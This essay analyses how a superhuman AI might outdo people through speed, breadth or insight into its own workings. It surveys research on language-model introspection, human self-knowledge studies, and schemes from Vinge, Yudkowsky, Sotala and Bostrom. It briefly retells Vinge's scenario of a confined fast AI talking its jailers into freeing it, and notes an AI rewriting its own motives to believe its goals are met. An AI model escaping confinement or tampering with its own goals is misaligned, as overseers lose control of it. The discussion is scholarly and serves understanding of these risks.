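# Speed, Breadth and Insight: The Forms a Superhuman AI's Advantage over Humans Could Take

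## Speed, breadth and insight: what the terms mean

An artificial intelligence might outperform people by thinking faster, by mastering more subjects, or by examining and repairing its own workings. These advantages are easy to confuse, but an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a reasoner, human or machine, estimates risks well except that it ignores how common something is before the evidence comes in. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test catches every case but also gives a false alarm for 5 percent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them is ill. A positive result therefore means roughly a 2 percent chance of illness, but the reasoner estimates 95 percent.

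If this reasoner ran a thousand times faster, it would reach 95 percent in a thousandth of the time. If it learned fifty more fields, from tax law to geology, it would misjudge audits and ore samples just as it misjudged patients. Even if one of those fields were statistics, it would learn the correct rule but might not notice that it breaks the rule itself. If it could instead trace its wrong answers to the step that leaves out the one-in-a-thousand figure, and fix that step, it would answer 2 percent and judge the audits correctly too, without running faster or learning a new subject.

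*Speed* is how quickly an agent completes a given piece of thinking. A thousand copies working side by side get more work done in a day, but no single line of thought finishes sooner, so the number of copies is counted separately from speed. *Breadth* is the range of fields in which an agent performs at or above a stated human level. The level matters because a system may match a first-year student in forty fields and a specialist in two. *Insight* is the ability to inspect and correct one's own components. Psychologists also use the word for suddenly seeing the solution to a puzzle, but this report does not. These three categories differ from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known division of superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms.

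Insight consists of *self-inspection*, which means finding out how one's own components work and where they fail, and *self-correction*, which means changing them to remove a fault. A reasoner may know exactly which step ignores the base rate but be unable to change it, or be able to change any of its parts but not know which one to change. Revising an answer after rereading it does not count as self-correction. If the reasoner looks again at the patient and changes 95 to 2, it has corrected only that answer and will still answer 95 for the next patient.

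### Routes to self-knowledge

The reasoner could learn of its fault in several ways. One is *introspection*, which is self-inspection from within the running computation, without tools. The reasoner would notice, while still working on the patient's case, that the figure of one in a thousand had dropped out of its reasoning. Another is *external self-study*, in which it would use tools to read its own code, its stored parameters or a recording of its activity, much as a neurologist might study her own brain scan. Anyone else with the same tools and records could do this equally well.

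The AI could also infer the fault from its own behaviour. It could compare its last hundred estimates with how many patients turned out to be ill, and conclude that something in it overestimates how likely rare diseases are. This is useful, but it doesn't identify the component at fault, and a colleague with the same data would learn as much.

### What a language model can reach while it answers

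Most of the experimental work concerns large language models, programs that continue a text one piece at a time, and for them the routes depend on some facts about how the programs run. A model's *weights* are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that determine what it computes. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. When a text comes in, the program cuts it into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list then travels through a stack of layers, each of which uses its own weights to update it. The lists that exist between layers are the *hidden states*, also called activations. Roughly,

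h(n+1) = h(n) + f(h(n), W(n)),

where h(n) is the hidden state that enters layer n, W(n) stands for that layer's weights, and f is the calculation the layer performs. (In practice f also draws on the hidden states of earlier tokens.) One trip through the whole stack is a *forward pass*. It ends in a score for every possible next token; the program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights are therefore the same for every question, while the hidden states differ with every text.

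A model cannot read its weights or hidden states like a file while it answers. The weights shape each step, but the model never receives their values as input, as it does the words of a question. Hidden states, however, feed into later layers, so a hidden state can affect the answer to a question about that state. This is the only route that could allow introspection within a forward pass, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that the resulting answer will be true.

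The other routes are easier to arrange. A model rereads the text it has written each time it adds a token, so it can draw inferences from its own behaviour. If an operator gives it a command line and a copy of its weights, it can open the copy as any program could, which would be external self-study. Commercial models do not have this access in conversations with ordinary users.

### Privileged access

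An agent has *privileged access* to its own states if it can know them in a way that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs cannot. According to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), orthodox philosophical accounts treat privileged access and immediacy as hallmarks of introspection. On these accounts, I know my own mind directly, while others must infer what I think from external evidence and may be mistaken.

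Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, proposes that a model M1 has privileged access if it explains itself more faithfully than a second model M2 can explain it, where M2 has equal resources for training and running and can see M1's inputs and outputs. Without the condition on resources, M1 could try a question on itself a hundred times and report the pattern, which would look like self-knowledge even though M2 could do the same with the same hundred trials. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) includes computation in its definition of introspection, requiring the process to be more reliable than one that uses equal or less computation and is available to a third party.

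*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* defends a less demanding, "lightweight" notion of introspection that requires neither immediacy nor privileged access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that a model could then count as introspecting when it reads its own transcript and infers something that any other reader could infer. It raises the same objection to *Looking Inward* (2024), which defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from one's training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* also separates a model's knowledge of its states from its knowledge of how it would respond to a hypothetical prompt, and prefers to call the latter self-modelling.

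External self-study is hard to place in this comparison. A model that reads its own weights may learn things that no observer of its inputs and outputs could, but this advantage comes from having the weights file, so anyone who receives a copy gains it too. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on whether current models have privileged access in the stricter sense as mixed.

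### The human baseline

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave reasons to doubt that people pass this test easily. In their best-known study, run in a shop and presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked outright whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

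A less famous experiment in the same article bears more closely on privileged access. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, had women read a long file on a job applicant. The file varied in five respects, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and then said how far each factor had influenced their ratings. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such factors would influence them. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98, so the readers' accuracy need not have come from self-knowledge. The readers' correlations were −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she seemed and 0.11 for how flexible she seemed, and the outsiders did about as badly.

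Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked for their reasons, they mostly rely on a shared theory of what usually causes what. Because this theory is sometimes right, so are their reports. Nisbett and Wilson also proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has a general description of the situation. The comparison between M1 and M2, made decades later, is nearly the same test.

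The evidence has limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson state themselves. They picked situations in which they expected people to go wrong (though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports). Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Subjects were also questioned only afterwards, so the studies cannot show that trained people, interrupted in mid-thought, would do no better. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data concluded that the subjects did have some access to their own processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study asks about the causes of a decision, whereas the proper target of introspection is the process of deciding. That seems a fair point about the word "introspection", but anyone who hopes to repair a fault still needs to know its causes.

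Later research asks whether people even keep track of what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time, and no more than 26 percent by any measure. Many then explained a choice they had not made, some by citing features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues named the effect *choice blindness*. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found it again among shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea and detected no more than a third of the swaps.

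Researchers now dispute how blind these people were. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. The participants reported 56.4 percent of the swaps immediately. When told of the manipulation afterwards, they identified about 84 percent of the swaps, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened after swaps they had not reported at the time. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. In an earlier study, *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 participants missed nearly 41 percent of alterations to their ratings of faces, but when later asked to recall the original ratings, they adopted the false one in only 3 percent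 of trials.

I don't think this refutes the 2005 result, because a computer display with a five-second look at each picture gives people more chance to become suspicious than a well-executed card trick does.

It does suggest that silence is a poor measure of what people notice. The fluent explanations are still a problem either way, because eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for the picture they had not chosen. People can evidently explain a decision convincingly without referring to the one they actually made.

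Human self-correction is crude, because nobody can select one connection between two neurons and change its strength at will. People change their brains indirectly. Someone who neglects base rates can practise on worked examples until the right habit forms, without learning which neurons changed. A drug alters the chemistry of a great many cells at once, and a surgeon can remove or stimulate a region of tissue, but not at the fine scale at which a habit of reasoning is stored. A neural network's weights, by contrast, are numbers in a file, and a program with permission to write to the file can change any one of them exactly, though knowing which to change is harder.

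### A definition of introspection for any mind

Human introspection is so contested that it makes an uncertain model for machines. In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) therefore start from a definition meant to cover animals, people, artificial systems and even aliens. They define introspection as a process by which a cognitive system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour at the time. A person who notices a strong temptation to start an argument, and so leaves the room, has introspected in this sense. The states need not be conscious, and the system need not represent them *as* mental states. "Current" states include stored beliefs and memories as well as passing thoughts.

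The definition also leaves open how direct the process is. Kammerer and Frankish compare a mercury thermometer, in which the temperature directly moves the mercury, with the pixels of a weather app, which depend on the temperature only through a long chain of steps. Introspection could resemble either, so their definition includes processes in which a system interprets itself using a general theory of minds. This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson thought their subjects were doing.

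They do exclude a scientist who forms beliefs about her own mind from behavioural data or brain images. They say she is not introspecting, because with present technology such methods would not usually provide information in time to guide what she is doing.

Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, replies that the definition is far too general. He invents "bistrospection", the process by which a system represents local restaurants in a way that can guide its behaviour. Aliens who mistake a restaurant for a fuel depot are bistrospecting, and so is a man who looks up places to eat on his phone, but the two cases have nothing in common worth studying. Stoljar is also baffled by the appeal to present technology in a project about possible minds. He imagines a scientist who experiments on himself, as Jonas Salk did with his polio vaccine. This scientist studies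 his own mental states from behavioural evidence and acts on what he finds, and the definition does not exclude him.

This second complaint is especially strong for artificial systems. A program that could record its own hidden states, analyse them with a separate tool and adjust its next step within a second would satisfy Kammerer and Frankish's definition, even though it would be doing the same thing as their scientist, only faster. Whether a process counted as introspection or external self-study would then depend on the speed of the equipment.

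Stoljar's remedy is to add two words, making introspection a *distinctive* process by which a system represents its own *conscious* mental states. "Distinctive" means different from the perception and inference we use to learn about the conscious states of others. This definition excludes the scientist, whatever her equipment, and also excludes self-interpretation. But it makes introspection in machines harder to study, because no experiment on a language model could count as evidence of introspection until someone had settled whether the model has conscious states.

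The narrower sense of introspection given earlier is self-inspection from within the running computation, without tools. It draws on both views, since it excludes the scientist and the program with the fast recorder, which both use tools, and assumes nothing about consciousness. It leaves open whether such a process also gives a system privileged access, which is a question for experiment.

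## How theorists have classified the advantages of machine minds

Theorists have been classifying the possible advantages of machine minds since at least the early 1990s. They agree that speed is one advantage but disagree about the others. They rarely give breadth its own category, and they divide insight among categories such as self-improvement and editability.

### Speed, and what might lie beyond it

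In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) classifies a human-equivalent mind that runs faster as *weakly superhuman*. He introduces the category while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely confined. He asks readers to imagine being held by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he argues, the prisoners would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He expects such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed would be tens of thousands of years of experience.

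*Strong superhumanity* would be something more, though Vinge admits that he cannot say precisely what. He asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight (in the everyday sense of the word). At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those years in under nine hours, but it would still have a dog's mind. Vinge thinks the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired that mind first. He does not discuss who would do the rewiring, which matters here. A surgeon could give the dog a better mind, but the dog would have insight if it worked out what its brain lacked and did the rewiring itself.

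Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". All three must be broad, because Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

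*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, explains why the collective form is usually like a poorer version of the speed form. Someone who runs at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. A collective also needs tasks that break into parts, and its members lose time communicating. The notes mention one point in its favour, that its members have different knowledge and approaches, but add that a single fast system could try different approaches in turn.

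Bostrom explains quality superintelligence mainly by comparison, as intelligence that exceeds human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence exceeds that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes although their minds otherwise work normally. Ordinary musical ability must therefore depend on specialised circuitry as well as general brainpower. If so, there may be other talents that no human has because the human brain lacks the circuitry for them.

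### Insight under other names

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave insight a much more prominent place in "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" (2002). His list of ways other minds might outdo human ones includes fast serial processing, extra hardware and better support for "introspective perception and manipulation". He observes that people can think about their thoughts but not about individual neurons. They also cannot watch or adjust how they allocate attention, form memories or reinforce skills.

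Yudkowsky proposed building an AI with these abilities in mind from the start. He called it a *seed AI*, meaning one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement (an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems do the next round of work better). It might also have a sense for code that would let it perceive the structure of a program much as people perceive shapes. He compared human programmers, who lack this sense, to blind painters without even a visual cortex who place one pixel at a time.

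He expected self-understanding to come in stages. At the lowest, the system can tidy its code without changing the underlying method, as compilers already do. At the next, it has simple beliefs about what its code is for, so it can see that two differently written routines serve the same purpose. At the third, it can connect a measure of its own performance, such as how quickly it thinks of a useful concept, with the algorithm responsible, and then invent and test a replacement. At the highest, it can trace the connection from the idea of intelligence, through its own thinking, to its source code and stored data. A reasoner that neglects base rates would need to reach roughly the third stage to repair itself, since it must link its bad estimates to the step that produces them.

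Yudkowsky soon had doubts about the paper. In a mailing list message, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, Yudkowsky (2006) said that many of his opinions had changed since 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he added that he had thought he was writing about AI when he was writing about human intelligence. A more practical problem is that he imagined a mind made largely of code that programmers had written and could explain. A language model's code is comparatively short, and most of what the model has learned is in its weights, billions of numbers that no person wrote and that a sense for code would not help it understand.

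*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) sorts the advantages of machine minds by their source. Hardware advantages include faster serial processing, more parallel processing and more memory. Self-improvement advantages include better algorithms, new mental modules and changes to the mind's own motives. Co-operative advantages come from copying minds, passing skills between them and having them work together without conflict. The last category, human handicaps, covers faulty heuristics, biases and socially motivated thinking, all of which a machine might lack. A machine that never neglected base rates, for example, would have an advantage over a person who does, but this would not in itself enable it to find and repair its other faults.

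Sotala says that to improve itself, a mind must understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible. An AI could perhaps do this by reading its own design documents, but an *upload*, a human mind transferred to software, would find it harder. Sotala also describes a cruder method that either could use, in which the mind makes thousands or millions of copies of itself, alters each in a different way, tests them over a long period and deletes the ones that do no better. This could work even if the mind understood very little of its own architecture. But a mind that edits its motives might make itself falsely believe that it has achieved its goals, and then no longer want to undo the change. It could try to prove in advance that a change was safe, although theorems about self-reference limit what such proofs can establish.

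Better algorithms can improve performance more than faster hardware does. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Human researchers found those algorithms, and the benchmark covers only one kind of problem, so it gives an idea of the possible gains but isn't evidence that a machine could achieve them by studying itself. Sotala also thinks self-improvement could lead to breadth, because a mind able to design specialised modules for itself might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain, even on hardware no better than a brain.

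Outside his three forms, Bostrom comes closest to discussing insight in a list of ten advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Five concern hardware: the speed of the components, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and a group that includes reliability and lifespan. The other five concern software: editability, duplicability, goal coordination, memory sharing, and new modules or algorithms. Bostrom uses *editability* to mean that it is easier to experiment with changes in software than in living tissue. For example, an experimenter could add neurons to one area of an emulated brain and see what happens.

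Editability makes self-correction possible, but it is not the same as insight. In Bostrom's example, the experimenter could be a programmer, and the emulated brain would not have to know about the change.

| Classification | Speed | Breadth | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Weak superhumanity | No separate place | Hinted at in the rewired dog |
| Yudkowsky | Fast serial processing | New senses, such as one for code | Introspective perception and manipulation |
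| Sotala | Hardware advantages | A possible result of designing new modules | Self-improvement advantages |
| Bostrom | Speed superintelligence | Part of the definition of any superintelligence | Editability, which makes self-correction possible |

Insight therefore does not match speed, numbers or quality, Bostrom's three forms. It is closest to quality, but quality concerns what a mind can think, whereas insight concerns what it can find out and change about itself. Humans are far above chimpanzees in quality, to use Bostrom's comparison, yet for nearly all of their history they did not know what neurons were, and they still cannot rewire themselves at will. A program of modest ability that could find and repair a fault in its own reasoning would have some insight, even if it had no thoughts beyond human reach.

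A defender of Bostrom's scheme could classify the ability to perceive one's own components under quality, as one of the talents no human has. The category is loose enough to allow this, but it would then cover both a mind that is brilliant at physics but cannot perceive its own components and a mind with the opposite profile. Anyone interested in self-repair would have to separate them again.

A few writers rank minds by self-knowledge. *Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence*, a forum post from 2025, puts humans, great apes, corvids and dolphins in one tier because they can monitor their own thinking, and most fish and insects in a tier below. This ranking covers only self-inspection, and only a rather general kind. For example, a crow that knows it is unsure where it hid its food cannot inspect the brain cells that store the memory.

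### Whether quality reduces to speed

According to one argument, an advantage in quality is really only an advantage in speed. A *Turing machine* is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules, and as far as anyone knows it can carry out every computation that any machine can. A patient person with paper and pencil can follow the same rules. If a quality superintelligence runs on a computer, then a person could in principle work through all of its steps and reach the same answers, only more slowly.

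The simplest reply is that a Turing machine has an unlimited tape, while human working memory is small. Bostrom puts it at about four or five chunks of information at a time, so nearly all of the computation would have to take place on paper. The person might copy out a proof, symbol by symbol, without ever having enough of it in mind to see why it works. Producing the superintelligence's answer with the help of paper would therefore not show that the person could think the thoughts behind it.

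Time is also a problem. A language model with 100 billion weights typically performs about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token it produces. A person who did one of these every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single token. Even a person who thought a million times faster would need about three weeks. This makes the argument useless in practice, which matters because Bostrom describes quality as solving problems that are for all practical purposes out of reach of the other forms. But it does not refute the reduction on its own, because a defender can answer that the person still lacks only speed.

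A more serious objection is that someone has to supply the right program for the clerk to follow. Suppose that a program 1,000 bits long would solve the clerk's problem. There are about 10^301 strings of that length, and a clerk who worked a million times faster would still need as long to search them as an ordinary clerk would need to search 10^295. Knowing which computation is worth doing therefore saves far more time than doing every computation faster. The search also works only if the clerk can recognise the right program. Bostrom suspects that quality matters most for problems whose steps nobody can check independently, so that piecemeal progress is impossible.

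A stronger argument for the reduction is that people search by forming abstractions, writing things down and building on each other's work, rather than blindly. This is how they reached quantum mechanics with brains that evolved for other purposes. Perhaps a mind that can do this has crossed a threshold, with humans above it and Vinge's dog below, and could discover anything given enough time. This may be true, but it is a conjecture about what people can discover, and the fact that they can follow any set of rules does not support it. People would also find the conjecture difficult to test, because they cannot list the ideas they are unable to have.

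The reduction would not apply to insight in any case, because people cannot discover the strengths of the connections in their own brains by calculating on paper, however long they spend. Someone would have to measure those strengths and then find a way to change them.

### How much speed is worth

Bostrom illustrates speed with a *whole brain emulation*, a software copy of a brain detailed enough to think as the original does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his passage, in which an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right, since a book that takes ten hours to read would take 3.6 seconds at the lower speed, and eight hours at the higher speed equal roughly 900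 years of unbroken thought.

In the same passage, a friend drops a teacup, and the emulation, running at the lower speed, watches it fall for several hours. That figure is somewhat too high, since a cup dropped from one metre lands after about 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes of the emulation's time. Even so, an emulation running at this speed would have to wait a very long time, as it experiences time, for a cell culture to grow.

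Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, 60 of them spent thinking and 40 spent waiting for experiments. If the thinking goes 1,000 times faster, it takes 0.06 days, or about an hour and a half. The experiments still take 40 days. The whole project therefore takes 40.06 days, and the overall gain is a factor of 2.5. In general, if a fraction f of the work becomes n times faster and the rest does not change, the overall gain is

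S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

Here f is 0.6 and n is 1,000, so S is 1/(0.4 + 0.0006), or just under 2.5. The formula is *Amdahl's law*. Sotala cites it in its original setting, where f is the share of a computer program that can run in parallel and n is the number of processors. As n grows, S approaches 1/(1 − f) but never exceeds it. Thinking ten times faster would shorten the project to 46 days, and thinking a million times faster would shorten it only to 40 days and five seconds.

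The formula assumes that the faster mind does the same project in the same way, but it might not. Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems, so the part of the work that benefits from the extra processors grows. A mind running 1,000 times faster would have about 110 years of thinking time during those 40 days of waiting, and could use some of it to design better experiments. If it got the same information from half as much waiting, the project would take 20 days, a fivefold gain.

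*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers what people could do with a room, borrowed from an anime series, in which time passes faster than outside. It finds surprisingly few good uses, partly because of Amdahl's law and partly because of the severe penalties for the humans inside. An emulated brain would avoid most of those penalties, so the essay concludes that an emulation could use a speed-up quite effectively, although it would still have to wait for processes that run at normal speed. Sotala makes a similar point about a "speed explosion", in which fast digital researchers design faster computers, run on them and design the next generation sooner. The cycle continues until it reaches a bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the machines.

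Extra thinking is also of limited use without good feedback. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviews research on human expertise and finds that practice without such feedback does little to improve skill. Chess masters and weather forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, become true experts, but stockbrokers and parole officers generally do not. A parole officer who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait years to see who reoffended. Some forecasts may be impossible for any mind, because small errors in the initial measurements grow with time. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them.

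### Better equipment or greater intelligence

A sceptic could grant all these advantages and still deny that they amount to greater intelligence, on the grounds that fast processors, large memories and perfect copies are equipment. A surveyor who replaces a measuring chain with a laser gets better results without becoming any cleverer, and a superhuman AI might likewise be an ordinary mind with excellent tools. The sceptic might add that it would be odd to call an AI's solution intelligent if nobody could ever explain it to a patient human.

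Part of this disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Sotala's 2012 paper adopts a common definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so anything that improves that ability counts. But the paper separates intelligence from *optimisation power*, which also includes an agent's allies and resources. This distinction partly supports the sceptic, since a thousand rented servers look more like a resource than a cleverer mind. Working memory is harder to classify. Bostrom suggests that a larger working memory might let a mind grasp at once relationships that humans can only work through by laborious calculation, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by being clever. But the boundary between a mind and its resources is less obvious for software than for a person with a notebook.

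The objection is weakest where minds differ in ability and their equipment does not explain the difference. Bostrom notes that elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do. Sotala's later paper traces human expertise to better *mental representations*, the structures an expert uses to recognize what matters in a situation and predict what will happen next. It retells the case of a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter than it should have been, and too quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor then collapsed into a basement fire he had not known about. A novice with a much faster brain would have had longer to look at the same flames but would not have known that anything was wrong.

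This shows that intelligence is more than equipment. But the lieutenant's representations were human and other people can learn them, so there may still be no level above the human one. Bostrom thinks there are talents that no human has, but this remains a conjecture.

Insight also depends partly on equipment. If people had an instrument that could read and adjust any single synapse, they would have much of the access to their own brains that software could have to its own weights, though they would still have to work out which synapses to adjust.

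## Arguments about whether insight can come apart from speed and breadth

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. Its circuits would add at enormous speed, but its thinking would happen at a higher level, among concepts and the links between them, and that level might have no way to use the circuits to do sums. People are in the same position, since their neurons carry out intricate calculations but they can't use those neurons directly to add up a grocery bill.

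Language models partly support his claim. The chips that run a large model almost never get a multiplication wrong. But when the model has to multiply two long numbers without writing out the steps, it relies on whatever method it learned in training, and its answer may be wrong. Like people, it does far better with a calculator program. But the calculator only works on the numbers in the question, and doesn't give the model access to the arithmetic behind its own thoughts.

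The same reasoning applies to insight. A mind can run on fast circuits, every one of which an engineer could read, and still know nothing about them. Hofstadter, though, treated self-knowledge as a matter of degree. Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes* reprints a passage in which he imagines a robot that has to choose between left and right. The robot has a symbol for itself that takes part in the decision. A standard chess program does not monitor itself and has no knowledge of where its moves come from. The robot monitors itself, but not "in complete detail", so it cannot tell where its choice came from.

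In another passage from the Rutgers collection, Hofstadter observes that people change their mental rules, and even their rules for changing rules, while their neurons go on working in the same way. He compares this to programs in Lisp, a language that lets a program alter its own structure. An observer can correctly describe such a program either as rewriting itself or as an unchanging interpreter that alters data. A fixed bottom level therefore doesn't prevent self-correction as long as the fault lies above it. For example, someone who neglects base rates can learn to reason differently without needing a different kind of neuron.

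### A fault that repetition cannot remove

Suppose an agent answers 100 problems. A fixed flaw makes it get 10 of them wrong every time. On each of the other 90, every try has an independent 0.8 chance of being right. One try at each problem gives 90 × 0.8 = 72 correct answers on average. If the agent is fast enough to try each problem 11 times, it can give the answer that comes up most often. For each of the 90 problems, the chance that at least 6 of the 11 tries are right is about 0.988, so the agent now gets about 89 right on average. More tries bring the average closer to 90 but can't raise it above 90.

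| Tries per problem | Average correct with the flaw | Average correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 80.6 | 89.6 |
| 5 | 84.8 | 94.2 |
| 11 | 89.0 | 98.8 |
| No limit | 90 | 100 |

The last column assumes that a repair makes the 10 flawed problems as likely to be solved as the rest. On these numbers, insight does not always help more than speed. An agent that answers once solves 8 more problems with the repair but 8.6 more with two extra tries. The repair helps a fast agent more, adding nearly 10 problems, because that agent has already removed most of its random errors.

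Breadth alone doesn't overcome a shared flaw either. If the agent learns 50 fields with 100 problems each, and the flaw blocks 10 problems in every field, the agent still can't solve 500 of the 5,000.

A defender of speed could say that an agent with more time should try other methods rather than repeat the same one. The reasoner who neglects base rates might drop percentages and count how many people in 1,000 test positive and how many of those are ill. If counting avoids the faulty step, the agent gets the right answer even though the flaw remains. It would also need some reason to prefer that answer to the one its usual method keeps producing. The base-rate example is also extreme, because the flaw leaves no chance of a right answer. If it left a 1 percent chance on each try, and the agent could recognise a right answer, 300 tries would succeed about 95 percent of the time. Speed can therefore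 make up for some flaws, but only when success is possible and the agent can tell success from failure.

### Insight in a slow and narrow system

Conversely, a program could have a good deal of insight but be narrow and slower than a human planner. One example would be a program that writes railway timetables and can do nothing else. It has 200 rules, takes an hour to write a timetable, and can read and rewrite any rule. When a train misses its connection, the program switches off one rule at a time and runs again. After at most 200 hours, or a little over eight days, it finds a rule whose removal fixes the fault, and replaces it.

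The program's insight depends heavily on its small size, because full access makes self-inspection easy only when there is little to inspect. If the fault needed two particular rules to act together, the program would have to test up to 19,900 pairs, which would take more than two years. A network with 100 billion weights that tested one weight an hour would need about 11 million years to test them all once, and few faults in a network are likely to come from a single weight.

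The program also needs a standard that counts a missed connection as a fault. Its designers could supply that standard because the field is narrow. A general reasoner encounters faults that nobody has listed, so it has to work out for itself what a right answer would have looked like.

### The case for linkage

The opposing argument starts from breadth. An agent that matches the best human specialists in every field can study neural networks as well as the best computer scientists can. If the agent is itself a neural network, it should be able to study itself in the same way, given a copy of its weights and the right tools. Self-correction also requires general skills. To correct its own base-rate neglect, for example, an agent must know how probabilities combine, design a test that isolates the faulty step, and check that the change has not damaged something else.

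AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, lists easier self-modification among the advantages an AI could eventually gain over people. It says current systems are hard to interpret, but suggests that an AI could learn to understand its own workings or build successors that are easier to understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that today's AIs understand their weights no better than people understand their own neurons. They expect this to change if AIs keep getting smarter.

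The weak step in the argument is the inference that an agent able to study itself would succeed in understanding itself. Human researchers have had complete access to the weights of many networks for years and can still explain only parts of what those networks do. An agent that equalled them in every field would share their limits. A more capable agent would be a better researcher, but it might also be a larger and more complicated network, and so harder to understand. Its insight would improve only if its research skill grew faster than the difficulty of understanding its own network.

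However, nobody has to understand a whole system at once. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner, but airlines still find and fix faults in their planes. If a network's functions can be separated, a fast agent or many copies could study them one part at a time. Speed and breadth therefore make insight more likely, but how much more likely is unclear from this argument, which also depends on someone giving the agent access to its weights.

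Building a more comprehensible successor would avoid much of this difficulty, but it is a different achievement from understanding the existing system. A watchmaker who cannot find the fault in an old watch may still be able to build a new one. The new system might have a great deal of insight even if its designer had none.

Some argue for a link in the other direction, saying that a system able to rewrite itself could make itself fast and broad. But the ability to repair itself would not be enough. The timetable program could perfect all 200 of its rules and still know only about trains. To add geology, it would need ideas about what a geological module should contain, which its existing rules would not supply.

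### Self-modification without understanding

AISafety.info points out that not all self-modification requires interpretability. Sotala's method of copying, altering, testing and deleting is one kind that doesn't, and the 100 problems show what resources the method would need and where it could go wrong.

Suppose the flawed agent makes 10,000 copies of itself and changes each at random. One change happens to remove the flaw, and the others have no effect. Each copy then answers the 100 problems once. The repaired copy scores 80 on average and the rest score 72, but about 190 of the unrepaired copies will score 80 or more by luck. If every copy takes the test ten times, the repaired copy will almost certainly have the highest average. This requires ten million answers, which only a fast system could produce. The agent ends up with a better version of itself without having identified the flaw.

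The result depends on who wrote the answer key. Suppose the agent wrote it using the same flawed reasoning, so the key repeats its wrong answers to the 10 problems. The original then appears to score 82, because its 10 mistakes are marked correct. The repaired copy appears to score 72, because it loses credit for each of those problems it gets right. The agent would delete the only copy that had improved, and extra speed would only make it more confident in that decision.

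### What the mathematics of self-reference permits

Several theorems concern programs that refer to themselves, and people sometimes cite them as proof that complete self-knowledge is either available or impossible.

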